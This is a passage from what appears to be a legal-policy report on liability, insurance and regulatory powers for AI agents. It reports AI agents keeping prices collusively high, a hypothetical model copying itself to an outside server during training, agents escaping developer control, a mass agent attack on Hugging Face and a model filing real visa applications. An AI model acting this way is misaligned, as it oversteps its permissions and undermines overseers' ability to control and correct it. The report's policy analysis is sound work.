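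How a company sets up its agent may matter as much as the agent's instructions. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price each round and saw their rival's past prices kept prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, working from summaries of their own results, ended up near the competitive price. Follow-up tests indicated that the information an agent received mattered more than the form in which it gave its price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators can't judge a pricing agent from its model and instructions alone.

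In one run, an agent faced a simple program that raised its price after every round with a sale and lowered it after every round without one. From the third round, the agent copied the program's price exactly. They split the customers, so the program kept raising its price and the agent followed. By round 21, both were charging the maximum. It would be hard to call this an agreement, since the program couldn't make one.

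Real markets have more sellers and more variety, which should make high prices harder to sustain. Suppose two firms split a monopoly profit of $100 a week equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes nearly $100 once, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. If its agent values next week's profit at 90% of this week's, continuing to share is worth $500, so undercutting makes no sense. If the agent values next week's profit at only 40%, sharing is worth $83, and undercutting is more profitable. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts on similar grounds that agents with different levels of patience will find it harder to keep prices up. Adding firms also makes sharing less attractive. With ten firms, each gets only $10 a week, so sharing is worth $100 even to the patient agent, about what it would get by undercutting.

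*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most of the research covers markets with only two firms, and that theory and laboratory experiments both suggest collusion is harder with more firms. But it also cites evidence from German petrol stations that the effect occurs outside simulations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

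### What competition law can reach

Recent US law deals mainly with companies that share pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained competition merely by each licensing the same software. The software recommended room prices, but the hotels were free to ignore them. Later that year, the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would limit the use of landlords' confidential data by RealPage, whose software recommends rents. New York banned landlords from using algorithms that coordinate rents.

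California went further with AB 325, which has applied to every industry since January 2026. It prohibits companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes it easier for claimants to get a conspiracy case past its early stages. But two shops that independently ask their own AI agents to maximise profits have neither conspired nor coerced anyone, even if both agents run on the same model.

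Companies can't count on blaming the software if there *is* an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the company's control. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". If two companies' agents exchanged messages and settled on a price, the EU would therefore have good grounds to hold both companies responsible. A US criminal case would be harder, because prosecutors would again have to find a person with the required intent.

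The FTC can also ban "unfair methods of competition", which need not involve an agreement. It tried to use this power in the 1980s against four makers of petrol additives whose separate business practices seemed to keep prices high. An appeals court stopped it in 1984 because the FTC had not shown collusion or other oppressive conduct. A case against independent pricing agents would face the same objection.

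The two petrol station managers would not be liable either, so comparing the agents with humans does not reveal a gap. The law tolerates the managers' behaviour partly because judges can hardly order a company to ignore its competitors' prices, and partly because people have trouble keeping such an arrangement going. If agents can keep one going easily, the second reason becomes much weaker, and legislators may want a new rule even though the old one works as intended. The experiments suggest that the new rule should cover how companies deploy agents, including which prices the agents can see, because a ban on collusive instructions would have caught none of these agents.

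### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose a retailer's agent falsely tells customers that a $5 delivery charge is compulsory, and a million of them pay it. Together they have lost $5 million, but each customer's loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

A class action lets one customer sue on behalf of all of them. If the lawyers take 30% of the $5 million and finding the customers costs $500,000, each customer gets $3. Many won't bother to claim it, but the retailer still has a reason to check its agent as long as it has to pay the full amount.

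US courts generally allow a class action for damages only if the questions that customers have in common outweigh the individual ones. A claim over the delivery charge should pass that test if the agent told everyone the same thing. If the agent worded each of a million conversations differently, the retailer will argue that the court must examine what each customer read and believed. Agents that tailor their messages to each customer could therefore make a class action harder to bring, even if nobody designed them for that purpose.

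Many companies also require customers to bring claims individually in private arbitration. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against class-action bans in consumer contracts. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced a class-action ban against merchants with a competition claim. The expert evidence would have cost each merchant at least several hundred thousand dollars, and none could have recovered more than about $39,000.

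Arbitration clauses generally bind only people who have agreed to them. A stranger harmed by an agent may therefore be able to join a class action when the agent's own user can't, even though having a contract is usually an advantage. If a shopper's agent accepted the retailer's terms without showing them to the shopper, the parties may dispute whether the clause binds the shopper. Lawyers have also learned to file thousands of arbitrations at once. If a company owes a $1,500 fee for each case, 10,000 $5 claims would cost it $15 million in fees, a strong incentive to settle.

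In the UK, an arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. But class actions that automatically include everyone affected are available only for competition claims. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a data protection claim for more than four million iPhone users because it would have needed evidence of the harm to each user. A competition claim against Mastercard went ahead on behalf of about 44 million people. Lawyers first valued it at about £14 billion, but it settled in 2025 for £200 million, or less than £5 a person before costs.

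Regulators can avoid much of this trouble. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken certain consumer laws, fine it and order it to compensate customers. The UK's financial regulator can require firms to find and repay customers who never complained. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can seek compensation for groups of consumers, including for breaches of the AI Act. The FTC is in a weaker position because it lost its main route to refunds in 2021.

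None of these procedures helps unless someone has broken the law. The retailer in this example made a false statement, so its customers have claims they can combine. If independent pricing agents had raised the price by $5 instead, a million buyers would have lost the same amount but would probably have no claim.

### Several companies behind one agent

Responsibility can also be divided among companies that supply parts of one system. Suppose an orchestrator agent runs a landlord's building by giving tasks to two specialised agents from different suppliers. The sensor agent reports a temperature of 50, in Fahrenheit. The heating agent reads this as 50 degrees Celsius and turns off the boiler. The pipes freeze, burst and do $90,000 of damage to the shop next door.

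Causation is fairly straightforward here because each agent made a difference to the outcome, whereas none of the ticket service's 1,000 owners did individually. The suppliers will dispute breach, since each can say its agent worked exactly as its manual described. The best defendant is probably whoever connected the two agents without checking the units.

Gabison and Xian (2025) suggest in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that, under US law, a principal could be liable for carelessly selecting an agent or failing to supervise it. Failure to supervise is the more likely problem once an agent starts choosing other agents itself. A company that runs a platform where different suppliers' agents work together may also be liable, depending on how much control it has over them.

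Courts dislike calculating how much each participant contributed, and when they can't separate the causes, they tend to hold everyone jointly and severally liable. This protects the shop, which would lose $30,000 if a court instead made three companies pay $30,000 each and one was insolvent. Gabison and Xian recommend that the companies agree in advance by contract how to share such costs. They also warn that if only the orchestrator's provider is liable, suppliers of the other agents have little reason to improve them. Contracts could correct this by letting the provider recover its costs from a careless supplier.

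This works less well when some suppliers are hard to identify. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that an agent may be built on open-source code from developers worldwide, which makes it hard to trace liability to any one of them. The number of companies matters more than the number of agents. Gabison and Xian limited their analysis to systems with up to tens of agents because they did not expect larger ones to be practical soon. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but all of them were OpenAI's, so nobody had to work out which company to sue.

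### Why a story with one victim misses these gaps

An auditor who works through one story about one victim could easily find the frozen pipes but would probably miss the rest. In the Alice case, a single agent broke into the server, so it didn't matter what other people's agents were doing. People who invent cases also tend to give the victim a loss large enough to sue over, because without a lawsuit the story wouldn't raise any interesting legal questions. And a price that is slightly too high is hard to build a story around, because there is no moment at which anything goes wrong.

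Reviewing each legal element works better for causation, and the waste plants example came from such a review. It would also show that independent pricing agents lack an agreement, if the reviewers include competition law, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left out. Listing every combination of facts finds the ticket service's problem only if causation is one of the columns, and the eight-case table had no such column.

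For small losses, an inventory is the most useful method if it records who may sue on behalf of others, which claims they may bring, and whether a regulator can order refunds. Incident reports help little with pricing because buyers don't know there is anything to report. The evidence from German petrol stations came from comparing profit margins before and after companies adopted pricing software, and competition authorities could make the same comparison for AI agents.

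Auditors who prefer to work with stories can vary the numbers in them. For example, they could run the ticket-service case with one agent that sends a million requests, then with 1,000 agents that send 1,000 each. They could then replace the service's $500,000 loss with a 50-cent loss for each of a million customers, and note at which step the victims can no longer recover their money.

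## Harms too large to compensate and agents with no owner

An agent can cause a loss too large for anyone to pay. Suppose an agent shuts down a country's power grid for a week and does $200 billion of damage, and a court orders the one liable company to pay for all of it. If the company has $20 billion, the victims get at most ten cents for each dollar they lost.

### The judgment-proof problem

The shortfall also makes the company less careful beforehand. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have.

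Let L be the loss, A the company's assets, and Δp the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of the loss. The precaution is worth Δp × L to society, but only Δp × A to a company whose assets are smaller than the loss. Suppose a precaution against the power cut costs $100 million and reduces its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $200 million to society but only $20 million to the company, so the company skips it.

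Limited assets also distort the decision whether to release the agent. If the release would earn $1 billion and has a 1% chance of causing the power cut, the expected damage is $2 billion. The company expects to pay only $200 million, so it releases the agent.

Those figures assume strict liability. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to take care, because a careful company owes nothing. If the precaution cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9%, taking it spares the company a 1% chance of losing $20 billion, which is an expected loss of $200 million, so the company pays for the precaution. If the risk falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, the precaution saves the company only $40 million, and the company still skips it.

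This complicates the case for strict liability for AI catastrophes. Weil answers in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that victims would struggle to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and that courts don't count "not building the system" as one. Negligence liability therefore does little to discourage an otherwise careful company from releasing a dangerous system.

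In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined whether AI companies are judgment-proof by testing whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed new money from investors. His figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, so they are a poor guide to what these companies could pay now.

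Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that other problems matter more, including the race for market share and overconfident founders. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. But $20 billion is a weak test, because a loss of $200 billion could exceed what even a very large company can pay. A rich company can also run a risky project through a subsidiary that owns very little.

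### Damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters that nobody could compensate. He would make companies pay before such a disaster happens. When a company causes a smaller harm that warns of a much larger one, the court would award compensation for the smaller harm and punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked.

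Suppose a company with $20 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the $200 billion power cut. It could not pay $180 billion of that loss, an average of $180 million a year. If the same weakness also has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million incident, punitive damages of $9 billion per incident would make the company bear that $180 million a year on average.

Weil concedes that his proposal wouldn't work very well if companies expect few warning incidents. For example, if the smaller incident had only a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the punitive damages would have to be $36 billion, which the company couldn't pay either.

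A company might also learn to avoid near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer whose agents keep breaking into outside servers could train them to avoid servers whose owners would notice. Weil recognizes this risk and would make the damages depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small incident would also have reduced the chance of the catastrophe.

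US law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. A statute could remove both limits, but the Constitution would still apply. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A punitive award of $9 billion would be 180 times the $50 million in compensation.

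Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts would estimate the link between small and large harms inconsistently, so companies might see lawyers as a safer investment than safety measures. He proposes that the government instead charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the expected cost of a disaster. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities, and a scoring system would reward honest estimates. The fees could help pay for safety research.

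The fee has an advantage over punitive damages because it can be charged before an incident occurs. But it depends on how likely a disaster is, and experts disagree widely about that. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee is $100 million at a probability of 0.01% and $1 billion at 0.1%. A scoring system can make people report what they believe, but it can't provide the missing evidence about the probability.

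### Will insurers do better?

Companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay all the damages they might owe, have little reason to insure themselves fully. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Weil would therefore make insurance compulsory and require more of it for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A company could train or release such a system only after an insurer agreed to cover it.

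Compulsory insurance gives a company good reason to take precautions if the insurer can check them and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't tell a careful company from a careless one, compulsory cover may make companies less careful, because they no longer have even their own assets at stake.

Some evidence suggests that insurers can raise standards. In the 2010s, cyber insurers' worries helped make multi-factor authentication normal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Insurers can easily verify that a company uses multi-factor authentication, but it is much harder to check whether an agent will obey its instructions in an unfamiliar situation.

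Many insurers have so far chosen to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. By April 2026, US state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so (CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the power cut would probably be uninsured.

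Insurance also can't replace liability, because a liability insurer has nothing to pay unless someone is liable. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore warn California not to expect insurance alone to make companies bear their costs.

Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to broad strict liability because many victims already have health or other insurance, and customers would pay for the duplicate coverage through higher prices. This objection is good for everyday accidents but weaker for catastrophes, which existing policies mostly exclude.

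### The nuclear precedent

The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped what a plant's owner would owe after an accident, which encouraged private investment (NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*). The plant's own insurance now covers the first $500 million. After that, owners can owe up to $158 million for each of the country's 95 reactors, whichever one had the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a surcharge, and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

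*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the developer of an AI model solely liable for a defined class of catastrophic events, without proof of fault and up to a cap. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, with insurance covering the difference, would make more money available for compensation than unlimited liability does. Japan, for example, puts no limit on what nuclear operators owe, yet the state had to finance much of the compensation after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

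The level of the cap matters a great deal. OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026) lists an operator's liability of only $80 million in Argentina. In the power-cut example, a company that adds $20 billion of insurance to its own $20 billion has $40 billion at stake. If the premium fully reflects safety, the precaution is worth $40 million to the company, which still won't spend $100 million on it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the cap and the cover reached $100 billion.

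Pooling can't easily make up that difference, because there are far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear reactors. If five developers shared a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe $40 billion, about 250 times what a reactor contributes. Trout's best argument for a pool is that its members would watch one another. US nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident. When one utility didn't heed its warnings, the body took them to the utility's board, which got the chief executive fired.

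### Deterrence without foresight or courts

Even a company that could pay in full will take too little care if it underestimates the danger. It might, for example, value the precaution's benefit at $2 million when the true figure is $200 million. Trout suspects that the most successful developers will often be those who underestimate the risk most. Compulsory insurance helps because the premium is based on someone else's estimate of the risk, and the company has to pay it before any harm occurs.

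Some catastrophes would also destroy the means of enforcing a judgment. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company has little reason to fear liability for a disaster if it expects the courts to stop working as a result. In these cases, the company's behaviour can only be changed by something that happens beforehand, such as an insurance premium, a fee or an official's order.

Lawyers disagree about how much to expect from liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil rejects that view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). They disagree less about catastrophes. Weil's insurance requirement would stop a company from releasing a system without an insurer's approval, which is a form of licensing with the insurer acting as regulator. He also concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law &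 AI, that liability alone won't produce enough safety research, since every company benefits from research that one of them pays for.

### Agents that nobody answers for

So far we have assumed that the victims know whom to sue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. After its owner dies, the agent keeps running for years and then causes harm.

Existing law partly covers this case. Since an AI system can't own property, the money the agent holds probably belongs to the owner's estate or heirs. But they may not know that the agent exists, and they weren't careless if they had no reason to look for it.

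If an agent has an owner but the owner is hidden, the law may hold that person liable, but the victim can't find them, so there is a remedy gap. Courts can sometimes act without knowing who the defendant is. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an English court granted an injunction over bitcoin that had been paid as a ransom to unidentified hackers. The bitcoin was at an exchange that could obey the order, but when an agent controls its money directly, there is no exchange to do so.

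An agent may also never have had an owner, for instance because another agent created it by copying itself onto a stranger's server. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether AI models can copy themselves without access to a data centre. The victim can at least ask whether the company behind the original agent was careless if that company is known, but may be unable to identify anyone responsible if the original came from an open model that many strangers had modified.

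*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses strict-liability offences for developers whose agents escape their control, and compares these developers to chemical companies whose products get into rivers. Such offences would let prosecutors charge a developer without having to prove intent. But prosecutors would still need to identify the developer, and the company's assets would limit what it could pay in fines, just as they limit what it can pay in damages.

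### Should the agent itself be liable?

Under maritime law, when a ship does damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The court would treat the agent as a legal person for that purpose, but the agent wouldn't need the other rights that people have.

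Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, dispute what the ship example proves. US courts have heard a case called *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, but nobody thinks the wine had legal rights or duties. Such cases let a court decide what happens to property whose owner is absent or unknown. If this argument is right, legislators could let victims claim an agent's funds without making the agent a legal person.

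Seizing an agent would rarely compensate anyone in full. Unlike a ship, which is valuable and hard to duplicate, an agent might control $4,000 and have copies on ten other servers.

The Law Commission gives reasons for and against granting AI systems legal personality. Legal personality could fill liability gaps, and it might encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' debts. An AI system that could be held liable might also have an incentive to avoid harm. But developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", and letting a system hold enough money to pay claims would be complicated. Courts would also need a standard of care for systems that are better than human professionals at some tasks and worse at others.

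The objection about shields is the most serious, as the judgment-proof calculation shows. Suppose the company behind the power cut could make its agent a separate legal person with $1 million and owe nothing itself. The precaution that was worth $20 million to the company would then be worth only $1,000, which is 0.1% of the agent's $1 million. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the agent to carry $200 billion of insurance, but they could require the same of the company without creating a new kind of legal person.

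The Law Commission doesn't recommend either answer. It says no current system is clearly advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but expects the option to get more attention as AI improves. Alexander and colleagues think that treating some future systems as objects could strain the law. They also distinguish two kinds of legal personality that people often confuse. The law creates a company's personality to organise rights and debts, whereas a human's personality is the law's recognition of something that already exists, and basic rights come with that recognition. Giving an agent the kind of personality a company has wouldn't settle whether it deserves the kind a human has.

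### Tying every agent to a person

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a less drastic solution, a public register that links each agent to at least one identified person or organisation. The agent would remain a legal object.

People who want to hide won't register, and the paper lists participants outside the framework among its limits. The scheme would therefore depend on banks, hosting companies and websites refusing unregistered agents. It is harder for an agent to keep running after its owner is gone if it can't rent a server or receive a payment. But it might use stolen computers, or a host in a country that ignores the register.

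A register would also go out of date when owners die or companies close. Yearly renewal would deal with this fairly cheaply if hosting companies had to suspend any agent whose registration had lapsed. Leibo and colleagues mention cryptographic addresses as another way to identify agents. An address can show that the same agent was involved in two incidents, but a victim still needs a person or a fund to claim against.

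Car regulation is a more complete model. Cars must have number plates and insurance, and in many countries a fund compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Shavell includes publicly financed funds among the remedies for victims of people who can't pay. A levy on registered agents could finance a similar fund for victims of unregistered agents. The fund would suit ordinary losses like Z's in the Alice case, but no plausible levy would cover $200 billion.

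### Putting money and identity into an audit

Most of the audits described earlier would miss these problems, because they stop once they find someone legally responsible. The entry in the eight-case table is "Liable" whether the loss is $800,000 or $80 billion. A lawyer who works through duty, breach and causation normally starts with a named defendant, and can establish all three even if that defendant has no money. AWO's question about whether a victim can enforce a right comes closer to exposing these problems, but its stories all involve an identifiable organisation and losses that it could probably pay.

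An auditor can test for both problems by changing the facts of an ordinary case. In the Alice case, the auditor can multiply Z's $800,000 loss by 100,000 and check how much Company Y, its insurers and any public fund could pay. The auditor can then restore the original loss, remove Alice and Company Y, and ask who would notice that the agent was still running, who could cut off its money, and whether anyone would have a duty to do so.

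## Powers to act before harm occurs, and which gaps matter most for catastrophic risk

An official can shut down an agent's servers or delay its release only if the law gives someone the power to do so. An inventory lists such powers beside types of harm, which doesn't show how early anyone can use them. An audit of powers follows a dangerous agent through its life instead:

1. The auditor divides that life into five stages: training, use inside the developer, release, the first serious incident, and spread to computers the developer doesn't control.
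2. For each stage, the auditor asks who may demand information, who may require safeguards and who may order a halt.
3. Beside each power, the auditor notes what has to happen before anyone may use it, how long that takes, and which companies it reaches.
4. Voluntary promises go on a separate list, because a company can withdraw them.

A stage has a prevention gap if nobody has the legal power to require safeguards or order a halt during it. The table shows the main binding powers as of December 2026.

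| Stage | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | California makes the largest developers follow their own published safety plans | Developers must notify the European Commission about the largest models | No AI-specific power |
| Use inside the developer | The plans must cover internal use, and California receives risk summaries | Probably outside the AI Act if the model never goes on the market | No AI-specific power |
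| Release | California requires a public report | The Commission can test a model, require safeguards or have it withdrawn | Some industry regulators can act |
| Incident | Developers must report some incidents to California | Developers must report serious incidents | Organisations must report breaches of personal data |
| Spread | Police can get warrants to remove harmful software | Police powers differ by country | Police powers and temporary emergency regulations |

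Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is training a model to run agents. During a test, the model copies itself to a rented server outside the company. Staff delete the copy and carry on training. The company hasn't decided whether to sell the model.

### What California and New York can do

The most important US law for this case is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

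The definition includes an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight and doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It also includes cyberattacks and escapes from the developer's control. California's legislators thus used a comparison with human crimes to decide what companies must plan for, without requiring that any person have a guilty mind.

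SB 53 requires the San Francisco developer's plan to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that large developers must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. State officials might learn that the company worries about self-copying, but SB 53 doesn't let them choose the safeguards or stop the training. If the company breaks its own plan, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company in the top tier.

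The state might not hear about the copy. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only in some circumstances, and not if a test was designed to provoke the deception. An incident that injured nobody, such as the Hugging Face break-in, may not qualify.

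SB 53's supporters see it as a way to learn which rules would work. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law trusts companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. From the other side, Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly risk summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. Both criticisms would be much weaker if inspectors could visit companies and test their claims directly.

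New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it. Illinois has also copied California's approach. These laws all rely on plans that companies write for themselves, so adding more states to the inventory does little to close the prevention gap.

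In November 2026, California officials recommended that the state set safety standards for AI, require independent testing at every stage and be able to order an immediate shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They also want a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input. None of this is law yet. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar shutdown requirement in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act on the recommendations quickly after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

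### Federal demands without a federal law

Most federal measures that look like regulation are voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An earlier executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier (most advanced) models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

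The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that oversees this work, uses firmer language. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force responded by saying that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

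A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. If the San Francisco developer didn't report the copy, the task force could complain and the government could stop buying the company's products, but no federal statute makes not reporting it an offence. An auditor should therefore list the demand under voluntary measures, despite the word "must".

Voluntary promises can still have some legal force. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as a deceptive practice, and it could try the same argument against a company that publicly promises safety audits and doesn't carry them out. It would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. The FTC can also demand documents and ask a court to stop a practice that is likely to injure consumers substantially. Of the powers in the inventory, this is probably the closest to a federal power to halt training, but training would continue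 while the agency tried to persuade a judge.

Presidents have some wider powers. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, requiring companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but a president could issue another as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, though it is unclear whether a court would count a data centre as such a facility.

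### The EU's powers over agents and unreleased models

The EU AI Act gives officials much more authority. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test the model, and require the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

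The Act's fit with agents is uneven. Its definition of an AI system already covers systems that act with varying degrees of autonomy, so the lack of a definition of agentic AI, which Nair (2026) criticizes in *Every Jurisdiction Is Building Regulatory Architecture Not Designed for Agents*, matters less than it seems. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding which models pose systemic risk.

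The rules for finished systems are a bigger problem. Many of the strictest depend on whether the provider intended the system for a listed high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. This works for a hiring tool, but an agent does whatever its user asks. Booking fitness classes is not a high-risk purpose, so those rules probably would not have covered a booking agent before it hacked a gym.

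The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the San Francisco developer plans to sell its model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, and must manage the risks throughout the model's life. If it keeps the model for its own researchers, the Act probably doesn't apply. This is a serious gap, since a developer's most capable model may be one it never sells. Even where the Act does apply, banning a model from the European market doesn't stop the developer from running it in California.

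European regulators have occasionally stopped AI systems under older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. An inventory of only AI laws would have missed this power. But the authority acted over privacy and children's access, and could not have used the same order against a dangerous model that held no personal data.

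### Emergency powers in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Other bodies have strong powers over narrower subjects. The medicines regulator can take an unsafe medical device off the market, and the data protection regulator can order a company to stop using personal data. Ministers can block the takeover of an AI company on national security grounds, but this power doesn't let them stop the company from training a model.

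The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers the broadest power. They can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy, money, communications or health services. The emergency must have happened or be about to happen, the need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within a week.

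These powers might cover an order to disconnect a British data centre while an agent was attacking the power grid. They are poorly suited to the San Francisco copy, because a single copy that staff have already deleted is a warning sign rather than an emergency, and because the developer's computers are outside British jurisdiction. By the time the danger was obvious enough to satisfy the Act, the agent might have copies in many countries.

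### Stopping an agent that has spread

In 2021 a US court let the FBI access hundreds of email servers, without first asking their owners, to delete hidden access tools that hackers had left there. A court could probably let police delete copies of an AI agent in a similar way.

The hackers' tools were easy to recognise and stayed where they were. A capable agent could rename its files, rent new servers or move abroad while officials were applying for the warrant. Suppose police can remove 80% of the copies each day, and each remaining copy then makes four more. If there are 1,000 copies in the morning, police cut them to 200, but by evening there are 1,000 again. Police might succeed in removing them all if they were half a day faster. Auditors can't learn this by checking only that a power exists, so they should also test how quickly officials can use it, preferably in an exercise.

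### What the bills' drafters think is missing

A bill shows what its drafters believe existing law doesn't do. Five bills from late 2026 suggest two quite different diagnoses.

Two of the proposals are mainly about liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, as Stanciuc reports. It apparently responds to the difficulty of proving that anyone intended an agent's attack, since a claimant could prove unreasonable conduct instead. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further because it would impose strict liability. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. These changes address carelessness and duty, the two points that Z, the cloud company in the Alice case, struggled with.

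The other three bills are about officials' powers, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they trust the companies:

- Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. Its drafters seem to think that what officials mostly lack is reliable information.
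- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** also uses independent checkers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The assumption is that officials act too late if they have to find a reason to object.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

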